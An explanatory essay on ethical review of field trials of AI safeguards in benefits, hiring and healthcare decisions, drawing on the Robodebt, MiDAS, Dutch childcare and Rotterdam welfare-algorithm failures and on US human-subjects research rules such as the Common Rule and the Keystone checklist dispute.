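# Ethical review for field trials of AI safety interventions on live consequential decisions

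## What is being tested, on whom, and who reviews it

AI systems now help officials decide who receives food assistance, employers decide whom to interview, and insurers decide which medical procedures to pay for. These are consequential decisions, meaning that they materially affect a person's income, work, care, liberty or family. Because the systems make mistakes, organisations add safety interventions, which are safeguards against harmful errors, to the AI system or the process around it. Examples include an automated checker, a second human review and a correction for bias. Often the only way to learn whether a safeguard works is to try it on real cases. If it fails, the harm falls on people who came to claim a benefit or see a clinician and never volunteered for an experiment. Ethical review of these field trials concerns who should examine the plan beforehand and what the organisers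 owe the people affected.

### Safeguards in benefits, hiring and care

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, a federal law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total, so states want to catch mistakes before money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) proposes a checker that works after a caseworker has made a preliminary decision. A language model reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match the pay stub, and an experienced reviewer looks at each flag. Arizona already uses data to find its highest-risk cases for an expert team, according to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*, but the language-model checker has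 only been simulated. In the simulation, combining flags with statistical risk scores brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions under the 6% threshold. Reaching it with risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time. These results rest on assumed rates of detection and correction. They also cover only overpayments and underpayments, and Chohlas-Wood did not measure whether the checker would reduce wrongful denials.

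In hiring, the vendor pymetrics built models that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games, and it tried to remove bias from every model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications that passed through those models between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators start to look for discrimination. But the regulators' guidelines apply to each job separately, and 10.62% of the positions the researchers could assess showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio under 0.8 that chance would not readily explain. Some of the models therefore failed the regulators' standard, even though pymetrics sincerely wanted fair models and had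 published reassuring totals.

The example from care is a trial at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Penda built a checker called AI Consult into its medical records. As a clinical officer (a practitioner with a three-year diploma) typed up a consultation, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the entry and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the checker and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the checker and 2.0% in the group without. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the checker, but the result was compatible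 with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Officers with the checker wrote better notes and treatment plans.

### From the laboratory to full use

These three safeguards differ in how directly they affect people. A laboratory test runs a safeguard on past, invented or simulated cases, so nobody's claim depends on it. The SNAP simulation, which draws on old audit records, is an example. In shadow mode, usually called a silent trial in medicine, the system works on real cases as they arrive, but decision-makers don't see its outputs, so the test cannot show how staff would react to them. In a live trial, the safeguard can change what happens to real people, as it could in the Kenyan clinics. In full use, the safeguard has become part of the ordinary service, as the bias correction had at pymetrics, and anything learned about it from then on comes from looking back.

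A pilot is a limited first use by the organisation that runs the service, whether or not anyone treats it as research. It can still be very large. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, began a six-year pilot named WISeR in six states. Private technology companies, which CMS invited to use AI, now judge in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures. The pilot could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. From the start, a human clinician has had to review every denial, and a company earns nothing from a denial that is overturned on appeal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

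The early record is mixed. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies within the first three months. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its agreement allowed three. CMS told another that its pattern of denials raised questions. The letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care, and they show that CMS was monitoring its contractors. But requiring a clinician to look at each denial does little for a patient who is still waiting for a decision.

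### The parties

Any such test involves an operator, which runs the service and is responsible for its decisions; a vendor, which builds the system or the safeguard; and an evaluator, who measures whether the safeguard works. It also involves the staff who use the system and the decision subjects, who are the people the decisions are about. In the Kenyan trial, Penda Health was the operator and the clinical officers were the staff. Researchers led from a Kenyan medical research institute did the evaluation, although Penda employees were among the authors.

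The roles are often less separate than this. In WISeR, the companies that supply the technology also carry out the reviews, and they are paid a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim. CMS counters that incentive with audits and penalties. At pymetrics, employers decided whether the vendor could ask applicants about their race, and the data included an answer for only 40% of applicants. Outsiders could check the bias correction only against the data that employers had let the vendor collect.

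Decision subjects have the least say. A recruiter can complain about a tool or stop using it, but an applicant may not know it exists.

### The benefits-office example

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend which applications to refuse. Caseworkers review the recommendations and overturn those they can see are wrong. In an ordinary month, 1,000 AI-recommended denials still go out, and 100 of them are wrong, so 100 households do not get money they are legally entitled to.

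The office now adds a checker that picks out 200 of the 1,000 denials for a second reviewer, who finds and reverses 60 wrong ones, leaving 40 wrong denials in place. On these figures, the safeguard has removed more than half of the harm, and almost no one at the office would think it a bad idea.

But caseworkers know that the checker is there. Suppose that they relax on the cases it does not flag, and let through 70 errors that they used to catch. The month's total is then

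100 − 60 + 70 = 110,

which is worse than before. The checker has performed identically in both versions. It flagged the same 200 cases and led to the same 60 corrections, and a laboratory test would give it the same score. Everything turns on how many extra errors the caseworkers let past: below 60 the office comes out ahead, above 60 it does harm.

There is some evidence that staff behave this way. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI. Their own findings are more hopeful. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, the candidate lists that were fairest by gender came from recruiters who first looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for themselves. However, the recruiters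 chose which jobs to consult the AI for, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result.

Staff can also pay too little attention to a safeguard. When Agweyu and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 of the red alerts in Kenya, the experts rated about 92% of them as safe and appropriate, yet the clinical officers followed the advice in full only 19.5% of the time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study at the same clinics, links this to a loss of confidence after the tool gave some ill-fitting answers. It is difficult to predict whether staff will rely on a safeguard too much or too little.

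The office could test the checker by dividing a month's cases into two groups, each containing 500 of the denials it would ordinarily issue. The control group, which goes without the checker, has 50 wrong denials. The checked group has 20 if the caseworkers stay alert and 55 if they relax. If the result were 50 against 20, the office could be confident that the checker helps, since chance very rarely produces a gap that wide. A result of 50 against 55 is much harder to interpret. With groups of this size, it is compatible with anything from roughly 14 fewer wrong denials in the checked group to 24 more, and most readers would conclude that the checker has no effect. To distinguish a true rise from 10% to 11% from chance with the usual reliability, the office would need nearly 15,000 cases in each group, or about two and a half years of its denials. A trial large enough to show that the checker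 works may therefore be far too small to detect modest harm.

The totals also don't show who is harmed by the errors. Of the 55 wrong denials in the relaxed version, 20 are errors that the checker missed and 35 are new, affecting households that would have received their money had the office changed nothing. The same thing happens, less visibly, when the safeguard reduces errors overall. If relaxed caseworkers let through only 30 extra errors in a month, the total falls from 100 to 70, but 30 households still lose a payment that the old procedure would have given them. The office meant well in every version, but its intentions don't establish which version it is in, or whether it may expose those households to find out.

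### Ethics boards and the Belmont principles

Medicine has long handled this difficulty with ethics boards, which review research on people before it starts and can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and usually research ethics committees elsewhere. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) proposals*, a guide by Staats from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, describes the board's key task as weighing the general benefits of research against the burdens on individuals. The Kenyan trial went through such a committee and also needed permission from two counties and a national commission. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product was outside its remit.

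Review boards exist because researchers abused people. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 set standards for experiments on human beings. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal health research money to have a review board and created a national commission to work out the principles that should guide research. The commission set out three principles in the Belmont Report of 1979, which HHS, the federal health department, publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. American boards still use those principles.

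**Respect for persons** means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and giving extra protection to those who are less able to. In practice it leads to informed consent, which means that people should receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without pressure. An applicant at the benefits office would find it hard to agree without pressure, because the office asking for consent also controls the money.

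**Beneficence** means that researchers should do no harm, and should make possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as they can. The commission saw that these two demands conflict, because "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and the learning may itself put people at risk. The benefits office faces this problem because it cannot find out whether its caseworkers will become less careful without giving them the chance to do so on a real person's claim. Under beneficence, the office must estimate the risk carefully and look for ways to learn the same thing with less risk to claimants.

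**Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The commission warned against choosing subjects merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and gave welfare patients as one example. It also said it is unjust to deny people, without good reason, a benefit they are entitled to, a description that closely fits a wrongful denial of food assistance.

The biggest difference between trials in public services and the drug trials that review boards routinely handle is that participants may already be entitled to the service, whereas a patient has no prior right to an unproven drug. J-PAL's *Ethical conduct of randomized evaluations* tells researchers not to withhold services that participants would otherwise be entitled to receive, and adds that a board's approval does not settle every ethical question. Staats places the hardest cases in a grey area where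 researchers join a programme that a government already runs, because the study's design may then keep an entitled person from a benefit. The Belmont commission observed in a footnote that social experiments may raise substantially different problems from biomedical ones, but it declined to make policy on them and passed the matter to a successor body.

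## What failed welfare algorithms did to people

Wrong decisions about benefits do damage that is less familiar to review boards than the injuries a drug trial can cause, and four properties determine how bad it is. Severity is how badly the error harms the person, from a late payment to a lost home. Spread is how many people the same error affects. A caseworker who misreads a payslip harms one household, while a mistaken rule in a computer system harms everyone the rule covers. Duration is how long the error lasts, including any time after somebody notices it. Reversibility is how far the organisation can undo the damage. It can repay money fairly easily, but it can't restore a tenancy or the months a person spent believing that they were in debt.

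In the benefits-office example, the 70 errors that relaxed caseworkers let through are severe for the affected households, but their spread is low because each error has its own cause. This limits the damage but also makes it hard to find, since correcting one case doesn't help the office correct the next.

The best evidence of what a mistaken procedure can do to people who depend on the state for money comes from four government systems that affected many people over a long time. All four were used to detect overpayments or fraud, and none was a safety intervention.

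### Robodebt

Under Australian law, most working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, instead took annual earnings from tax records, divided them evenly over the fortnights an employer had listed, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the averaged figure was higher and the person couldn't explain the difference, the department demanded money back. Australians came to call this Robodebt.

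Take a student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stops work, studies and claims a benefit for the other half. The year's earnings are A$13,000, which averaging turns into A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rate), the apparent overpayment is

(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,600,

and the scheme could add a 10% penalty. The student declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the later inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy.

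Before Robodebt, the department had for years used tax data matches only to select cases for review. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and, if necessary, obtained pay records from employers. Robodebt required recipients to produce the records themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. The letters deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would respond online. The royal commission that investigated the scheme gives these details in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

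Officials knew about the central error before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year the payments department compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). One official had reservations because nobody had tested the idea with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

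In May and June 2015 the department piloted a manual version on 1,000 recipients and then on 1,600 more. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. This should have alarmed the department, because not responding triggered income averaging. Staff drafted a brief for the head of the department, but in November a manager said it would not go to her. The commission thought she might have heard the results orally, or that staff might have been afraid to deliver bad news.

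In September 2016 the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had not properly evaluated the pilot, and it had not tested the online screens on users. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

By then newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough to prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's orders in individual cases but kept averaging in the others, which was easier because rulings at that level were not published. Outside solicitors reached the same conclusion in August 2018, in a draft that nobody finalised or acted on. Ministers stopped raising debts from averages alone only after the Solicitor-General, the government's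 second law officer, gave similar advice in September 2019, five years after the first legal warning.

One independent review took place, and it made matters worse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and criticised its letters, usability and planning. But he accepted the debts as accurate on the information available, and ministers then used his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. That July, *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by four of his staff (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues), also treated the calculation as sound, though it gave good advice about thorough user testing and a gradual rollout. Officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal position. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had done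 so intentionally and that another had intentionally misled colleagues while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. The Commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct, cleared four other people, and referred nobody for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak.

According to Justice Beach's (2026) judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded or cancelled the debts. A first settlement added A$112 million, and the new one provides up to A$475 million more in compensation. People the government collected money from can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid,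 can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric illness at A$50,000.

Beach also admitted a new group of claimants, people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. He noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the dates for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individual payments. According to SBS, about 125,000 people registered, which is well under a third of those from whom the government had wrongly claimed money.

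### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with heavier penalties. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with employers' records. When an employer had reported a quarter's wages, the system could spread them evenly across the quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through seemed to have been working while claiming benefits. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and failing to reply within ten days could lead to a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

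The agency stopped fully automated findings in 2015, after almost two years and a federal lawsuit. It later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings, and Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of about 40,000 findings the system had made alone, 85% were wrong. At that rate, an employee who rechecked 50 of them by hand in the first month would have found about 42 errors.

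The state refunded about $21 million. Penalties had already pushed some people into bankruptcy, and a refund years later did not reverse that. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software caused less of the harm in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials who received a high-scoring file got no reason for the score.

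Officials also selected whole groups of parents themselves, because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used. The repayment demands that followed ruined families. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common. An accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents into that process, but the process would still have ruined parents who had made minor mistakes.

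Here too, an early legal warning had no effect. In 2017 a lawyer inside the authority wrote that it had acted unlawfully in one group of cases and ought to compensate the parents, and the national ombudsman criticised the same cases that summer. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had upheld the strict reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

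Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. After the government promised each of them at least €30,000, nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many of them were still waiting for a decision on further losses. An organisation that has not recorded whom it harmed must ask people to come forward and investigate every claim, which can take longer than the wrongdoing itself did.

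### Rotterdam's fraud-risk score

From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people near the top. Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. Being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could each raise a person's score. The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations and had not chosen all of those people at random, so the scores could reproduce past bias in whom it investigated.

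A high score exposed a person to an investigation, with questions about bank statements and living arrangements, though it did not itself reduce anyone's benefit. The investigation could also lead to a penalty for an error that nobody would have looked for if the score had been lower. This harm is milder than a false fraud finding but much harder to detect. A person with a wrong debt can at least dispute the amount, but Rotterdam's recipients did not know that they had a score. The city's own audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended the model that year. There is no official count of people investigated needlessly because of the score, which leaves little basis for compensation.

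### Would a trial have prevented this?

Most of these failures were full deployments, and the people they harmed were never in a trial, although the failures are sometimes cited as a reason to keep experiments out of welfare offices. Instead of running a trial, Michigan applied an untested procedure to everybody at once. Australia's pilot, by contrast, covered only 2,600 people, 0.6% of the number who eventually received an unlawful demand.

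Widespread errors are also the easiest to find in a small test. The benefits office would need years of cases to detect a modest rise in wrong denials, because the extra errors are few and scattered. A few dozen files are enough to reveal a calculation that differs from the correct one 95% of the time. The Australian department had thousands of closed files in which an officer had already established the true figure, and it could test averaging on those without sending anyone a letter. The 2014 comparison was in effect such a test, and it gave a clear answer without harming recipients.

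The failure in Australia was that people with the power to stop the scheme did not act on the tests. The pilot also tested the wrong things. It examined whether the process worked for the department, based on whether people responded and how much money came in, but was not designed to check whether the debts were correct or how the letters affected recipients. Rotterdam had a similar gap, since a model's success in finding rule-breakers reveals little about the people who are investigated needlessly. Amsterdam later tried its own fraud model, Smart Check, on a limited scale before deciding whether to adopt it.

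A better pilot would not have made Robodebt acceptable, because the method was as unlawful for the first 1,000 people as for the 433,000. A pilot of a few thousand cases would also have been unlikely to reveal the rarest and worst outcomes. Someone needed to determine whether the demands were lawful before the first letter was sent.

### What the officials said in their defence

Governments usually justified these systems on financial grounds. They have a duty to recover benefits paid in error, and the Australian package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Some recipients had received too much, but the commission found that fraud was minuscule and that honest people with irregular hours could easily misreport their earnings. Officers had also already reviewed the most suspicious files for those years and had probably found most of the money owed. The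 savings never reached the forecast. Besides repaying what it had collected, the government now has to pay up to A$548.5 million for the second settlement, including legal and administrative costs, on top of the A$112 million for the first.

Australian officials also argued that averaging income was an old practice, that they used it only as a last resort, and that everyone had a chance to correct the figures. Before 2015, however, officers seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was steady. People who had moved house and never got the letter could not use the chance to correct the figures. The department also pointed out that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics replied that this meant a 20% error rate. Both sides were using a bad measure, because the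 80% included false debts produced by averaging.

A more serious defence is that human caseworkers also make mistakes and have prejudices, which is true. In the Michigan review, 44% of fraud findings were wrong when staff had played some part in them. That is a very high error rate, though far lower than the 85% for the system alone. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty. In the Netherlands, officials singled out groups of parents by hand. Keeping the old procedure because it is human means accepting errors like these.

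But the argument is only a reason to compare the system with the staff it replaced. The officials who relied on it had no measurement showing that their system made fewer harmful errors than those staff. In Australia, their one measurement, the 2014 check against manual calculations, strongly suggested the opposite.

### Judging the risk of a benefits trial

A trial of the checker in the benefits office would be much less dangerous than Robodebt. The checker can only send a denial to a second reviewer; it cannot create a debt or an accusation. New harm would come from caseworkers becoming less careful, and under pessimistic assumptions a one-month trial would limit that harm to 35 households. An ethics reviewer who refused the trial because of Robodebt would be ignoring the differences between welfare technologies. A trial of a new fraud detector that treats a failure to respond as guilt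 deserves far more suspicion, even if it has fewer participants.

Average losses do not show how severely individuals were harmed. The Australian government took an average of just under A$2,000 from each person who paid, and that figure covers both people who barely noticed and people who died. For the benefits office, a reviewer would want to know how many applicants have no savings and how soon a wrongly refused household would run out of food. What happens to people who do not reply to a letter also matters, since they are likely to include those who are ill, have moved or cannot read it. In three of the four cases, an unanswered or incomplete response could count as evidence against the person.

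The reviewer should also insist on seeing documents. The Ombudsman relied on assurances from the departments he was investigating, and the assurances were false. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law must accompany the proposal to Cabinet. An ethics board could likewise ask for such advice with each proposal, along with the raw results of any test on closed cases. It should also hear from front-line staff. Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer, began raising the problem with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. The commission found that the head had failed to engage with what she wrote.

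Reversibility depends partly on preparation. If the benefits office records which procedure handled each application, it can later find and pay the affected households without waiting for 70,000 people to apply. The trial's own rules should set out what the office owes them during the trial. Someone outside the chain of command also needs to read the results. The Australian pilot's most important finding was that 60% of people did not respond. This was known more than a year before the mass mailing began, but the people who ran the pilot never sent the head of the department the brief that should have reported it.

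## When a trial counts as research

An ethics board can ask for legal advice and raw test results only if someone has to show it the trial plan. In the United States, that duty comes mainly from the Common Rule, a regulation on research with people. HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies last revised it substantially in 2017, and researchers have had to follow the new version since January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). However risky a trial is, it needs review under the rule only if it is research, it involves a human subject, and the rule covers the organisation running it.

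### The tests

Michigan State University's *Defining Research with Human Subjects* reproduces a definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An investigation is systematic if somebody planned how to collect and analyse the information. Dividing a month's denials at random into two groups of 500 easily qualifies. "Generalizable" is harder to define, but it roughly means that the results should hold for people or places beyond the ones studied. The definition also notes that some service programmes include research, so calling a trial a pilot isn't enough to stop it from counting as research.

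Universities have to turn this into instructions for staff, and some go further than the regulation. Northeastern University's *Investigator Manual* says that researchers are contributing to generalizable knowledge if they intend to share what they find, even on a conference poster. Under federal guidance, however, a plan to publish does not by itself make a quality improvement project research. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the rule, reviewed emails it received between 2020 and 2024 and found that "When is IRB approval required?" was a common question (OHRP, *February/March Newsletter*, 2026).

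A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Intervening includes physical procedures and changes to the person's surroundings. Information is identifiable if the researcher could readily work out whose it is. That includes a benefits file with a name and address but not a monthly total of wrong denials.

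Finally, the rule covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports. It applies to other research only if another law or commitment requires it.

### One trial, three organisers

Suppose three organisations run identical versions of the benefits-office trial, with the same checker, caseworkers and applicants. In each, the caseworkers become less careful, so 35 households are refused benefits they would otherwise have received.

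| Who runs the trial | Is it research? | Does the rule reach it? | Must a board review it? | Households newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university with a federal grant | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an exemption applies | 35 |
| The office, for its own decision | Probably not | Doesn't matter | No | 35 |
| The vendor, with its own money | Yes | No | No | 35 |

The university wants to know whether checkers of this kind reduce wrongful denials, and it will publish the results for other offices to use. Its researchers change how the office handles people's claims and read identifiable files to find the errors. With a federal grant, the study meets every test, though it may still avoid a full review under an exemption for studies of public benefit programmes.

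The office only wants to decide whether to keep the checker. Its trial is just as systematic, but it isn't designed to teach anyone else anything, so it probably isn't research. That could change if the director decides beforehand to produce evidence for other states. An office that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason not to share its results, which is bad for the next office considering buying the same checker.

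The vendor's trial fits the definition of research better than the office's does, because the vendor hopes to sell the checker across the country and needs evidence that it works in general. But the vendor is spending its own money, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

The applicant whose food money stops has no way of telling these trials apart.

### Private firms

The vendor's freedom from review does not depend on how dangerous its product is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own review rules for the medicines and medical devices it regulates, and these bind private companies too. As Marshall University explains in its comparison of the two sets of definitions, the FDA's depends on whether an experiment involves a "test article", meaning a product of the kind the agency regulates. A company will generally need a board's approval to try out an experimental heart monitor on patients,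 but not to try out a checker on food assistance claims or job applications. If pymetrics had tested its bias correction at its own expense by randomly assigning applicants to corrected and uncorrected models, the Common Rule would not have applied.

The best-known example of the gap involves much lower stakes. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether the emotional tone of the posts they read affected what they wrote. Two of the resulting paper's three authors had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell decided that its review board didn't need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had only seen results. The journal later published an expression of concern, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

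Some states go further than the federal government. Maryland, for instance, requires all research on people there to follow the federal rules, regardless of who funds it. Journals and university partners can also require review, but a vendor that wants marketing material rather than a published paper doesn't need a journal or a university partner.

Universities used to narrow the gap voluntarily. An institution files a Federalwide Assurance, a promise to follow the rule, to receive HHS money for research on people. Until recently, an American institution could tick a box on the form to extend the promise to all its non-exempt research on people, including privately funded work. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) described a plan to remove the box, and an HHS newsletter announced in April 2026 that the new form was in use. According to CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*,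 institutions can keep the same policy internally, but OHRP no longer oversees it. The change also creates a problem for Virginia, whose protections for research subjects refer to the old box.

This will probably have less effect on whether trials are reviewed than on what happens after a bad review. Most large universities will presumably keep sending privately funded trials to their boards. But if a board approves the checker trial without proper scrutiny, a foundation funds it, and households lose benefits, OHRP will no longer be able to use the university's promise as grounds for investigating.

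### The Keystone checklist

The office's version of the trial does not go through review because its purpose is to improve a service. In 2007 and 2008, American hospitals argued fiercely about whether a project using a safeguard that worked counted as research or as service improvement.

Intensive-care patients often have a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein, and bacteria that get in with it can cause a deadly bloodstream infection. In the Keystone project in Michigan, a team led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University asked staff to follow a short checklist: wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and take out catheters that the patient no longer needed. The steps were not new, and the approach had already worked at Johns Hopkins's own hospital, but nobody knew whether it would work across a whole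 state.

*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham, Berenholtz and colleagues, 2006) reports data from 103 of the 108 intensive-care units that agreed to take part, covering 375,757 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day). The median infection rate was 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days before the checklist and zero three months after it. The mean, which the worst units pulled upwards, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by 16 to 18 months, and the researchers estimated a 66% reduction using a statistical model. The size and duration of the fall are impressive, but the study compared each period with what went before and had no separate control group, so something else happening in Michigan at the time could explain part of it.

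*Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* (2008) traces the dispute to a single complaint. The paper appeared at the end of December 2006, and by the end of March Johns Hopkins was answering allegations that it had broken the research rules. The university's board had treated the project as exempt. In July, OHRP (2007) told the university that it had found non-compliance. The project had a grant from the AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality. In a statement quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, OHRP reasoned that the project was research on people because its purpose was to find out whether the checklist reduced infections, and that it therefore needed proper review and either the patients' consent or a formal waiver of it.

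OHRP then told the hospitals to stop collecting results data until each had sought approval from a review board, as O'Reilly (2008) reported in *American Medical News*. Physicians protested that the precedent could stifle many kinds of safety work. Their alarm is understandable, since 67 hospitals had taken part and many others ran similar quality projects.

OHRP closed the case in February 2008. OHRP (2008) announced that the Michigan hospitals could keep using the checklist without being subject to the research rules, and it told Johns Hopkins in a letter that the activities "no longer involve human subjects research". Johns Hopkins's board had approved the data analysis in January, but OHRP now said the approval had been unnecessary. In a separate letter to the Michigan hospital association, Borror (2008), who directed OHRP's compliance division, wrote that the original project would likely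 have qualified for expedited review, a quicker procedure for low-risk studies, and for a waiver of informed consent.

American Medical News (2008) read OHRP's decision as a sign that the agency might reconsider applying rules written for dangerous biomedical experiments to minimal-risk quality-improvement work. The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* noted that officials had hardly changed their position. The second reading seems right, because OHRP never conceded that the original study fell outside the rule. It conceded only that the hospitals had moved from testing the checklist to using it, though patients got the same drapes and chlorhexidine in both periods.

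### Does improving a service need research review?

Keystone's defenders relied on a more general argument, which applies directly to the benefits office. It can be put as follows:

Premise 1: Quality improvement aims to make a service better for the people who use it now, not to produce knowledge for others.

Premise 2: The organisation could lawfully make the same change without measuring anything, and measuring adds no risk.

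The third premise is that the organisation already has a duty to run the service well and must answer for its mistakes, so the people affected are protected without an ethics board.

Premise 4: Review takes time, and people suffer preventable errors while they wait for it.

Conclusion: Quality improvement should not need research review.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because most interesting projects have both aims. Keystone made Michigan's wards safer, and it also had a research grant and produced a paper in a leading medical journal. Purpose is also easy to redescribe, since the director of a benefits office can truthfully call the same trial "learning whether checkers work" or "improving our accuracy".

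Premise 2 is the strongest part of the argument. A hospital can adopt a hand-washing checklist overnight, and it seems perverse to add a hurdle only when somebody proposes to count the infections. The benefits office is an even stronger example. If it switched the checker on for all 1,000 denials and the caseworkers became less careful, 70 households would newly lose money in a month, and no research rule would apply. The university's trial needs a review board's approval, even though it exposes half as many cases, with 35 households newly refused.

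But this is only a reason to treat the two similarly, which could equally mean looking harder at the switch-on. Measuring can also add risk. A trial with a control group chooses at random which applicants get the second reviewer, and the office would have no reason to do that if it were only trying to help this month's applicants.

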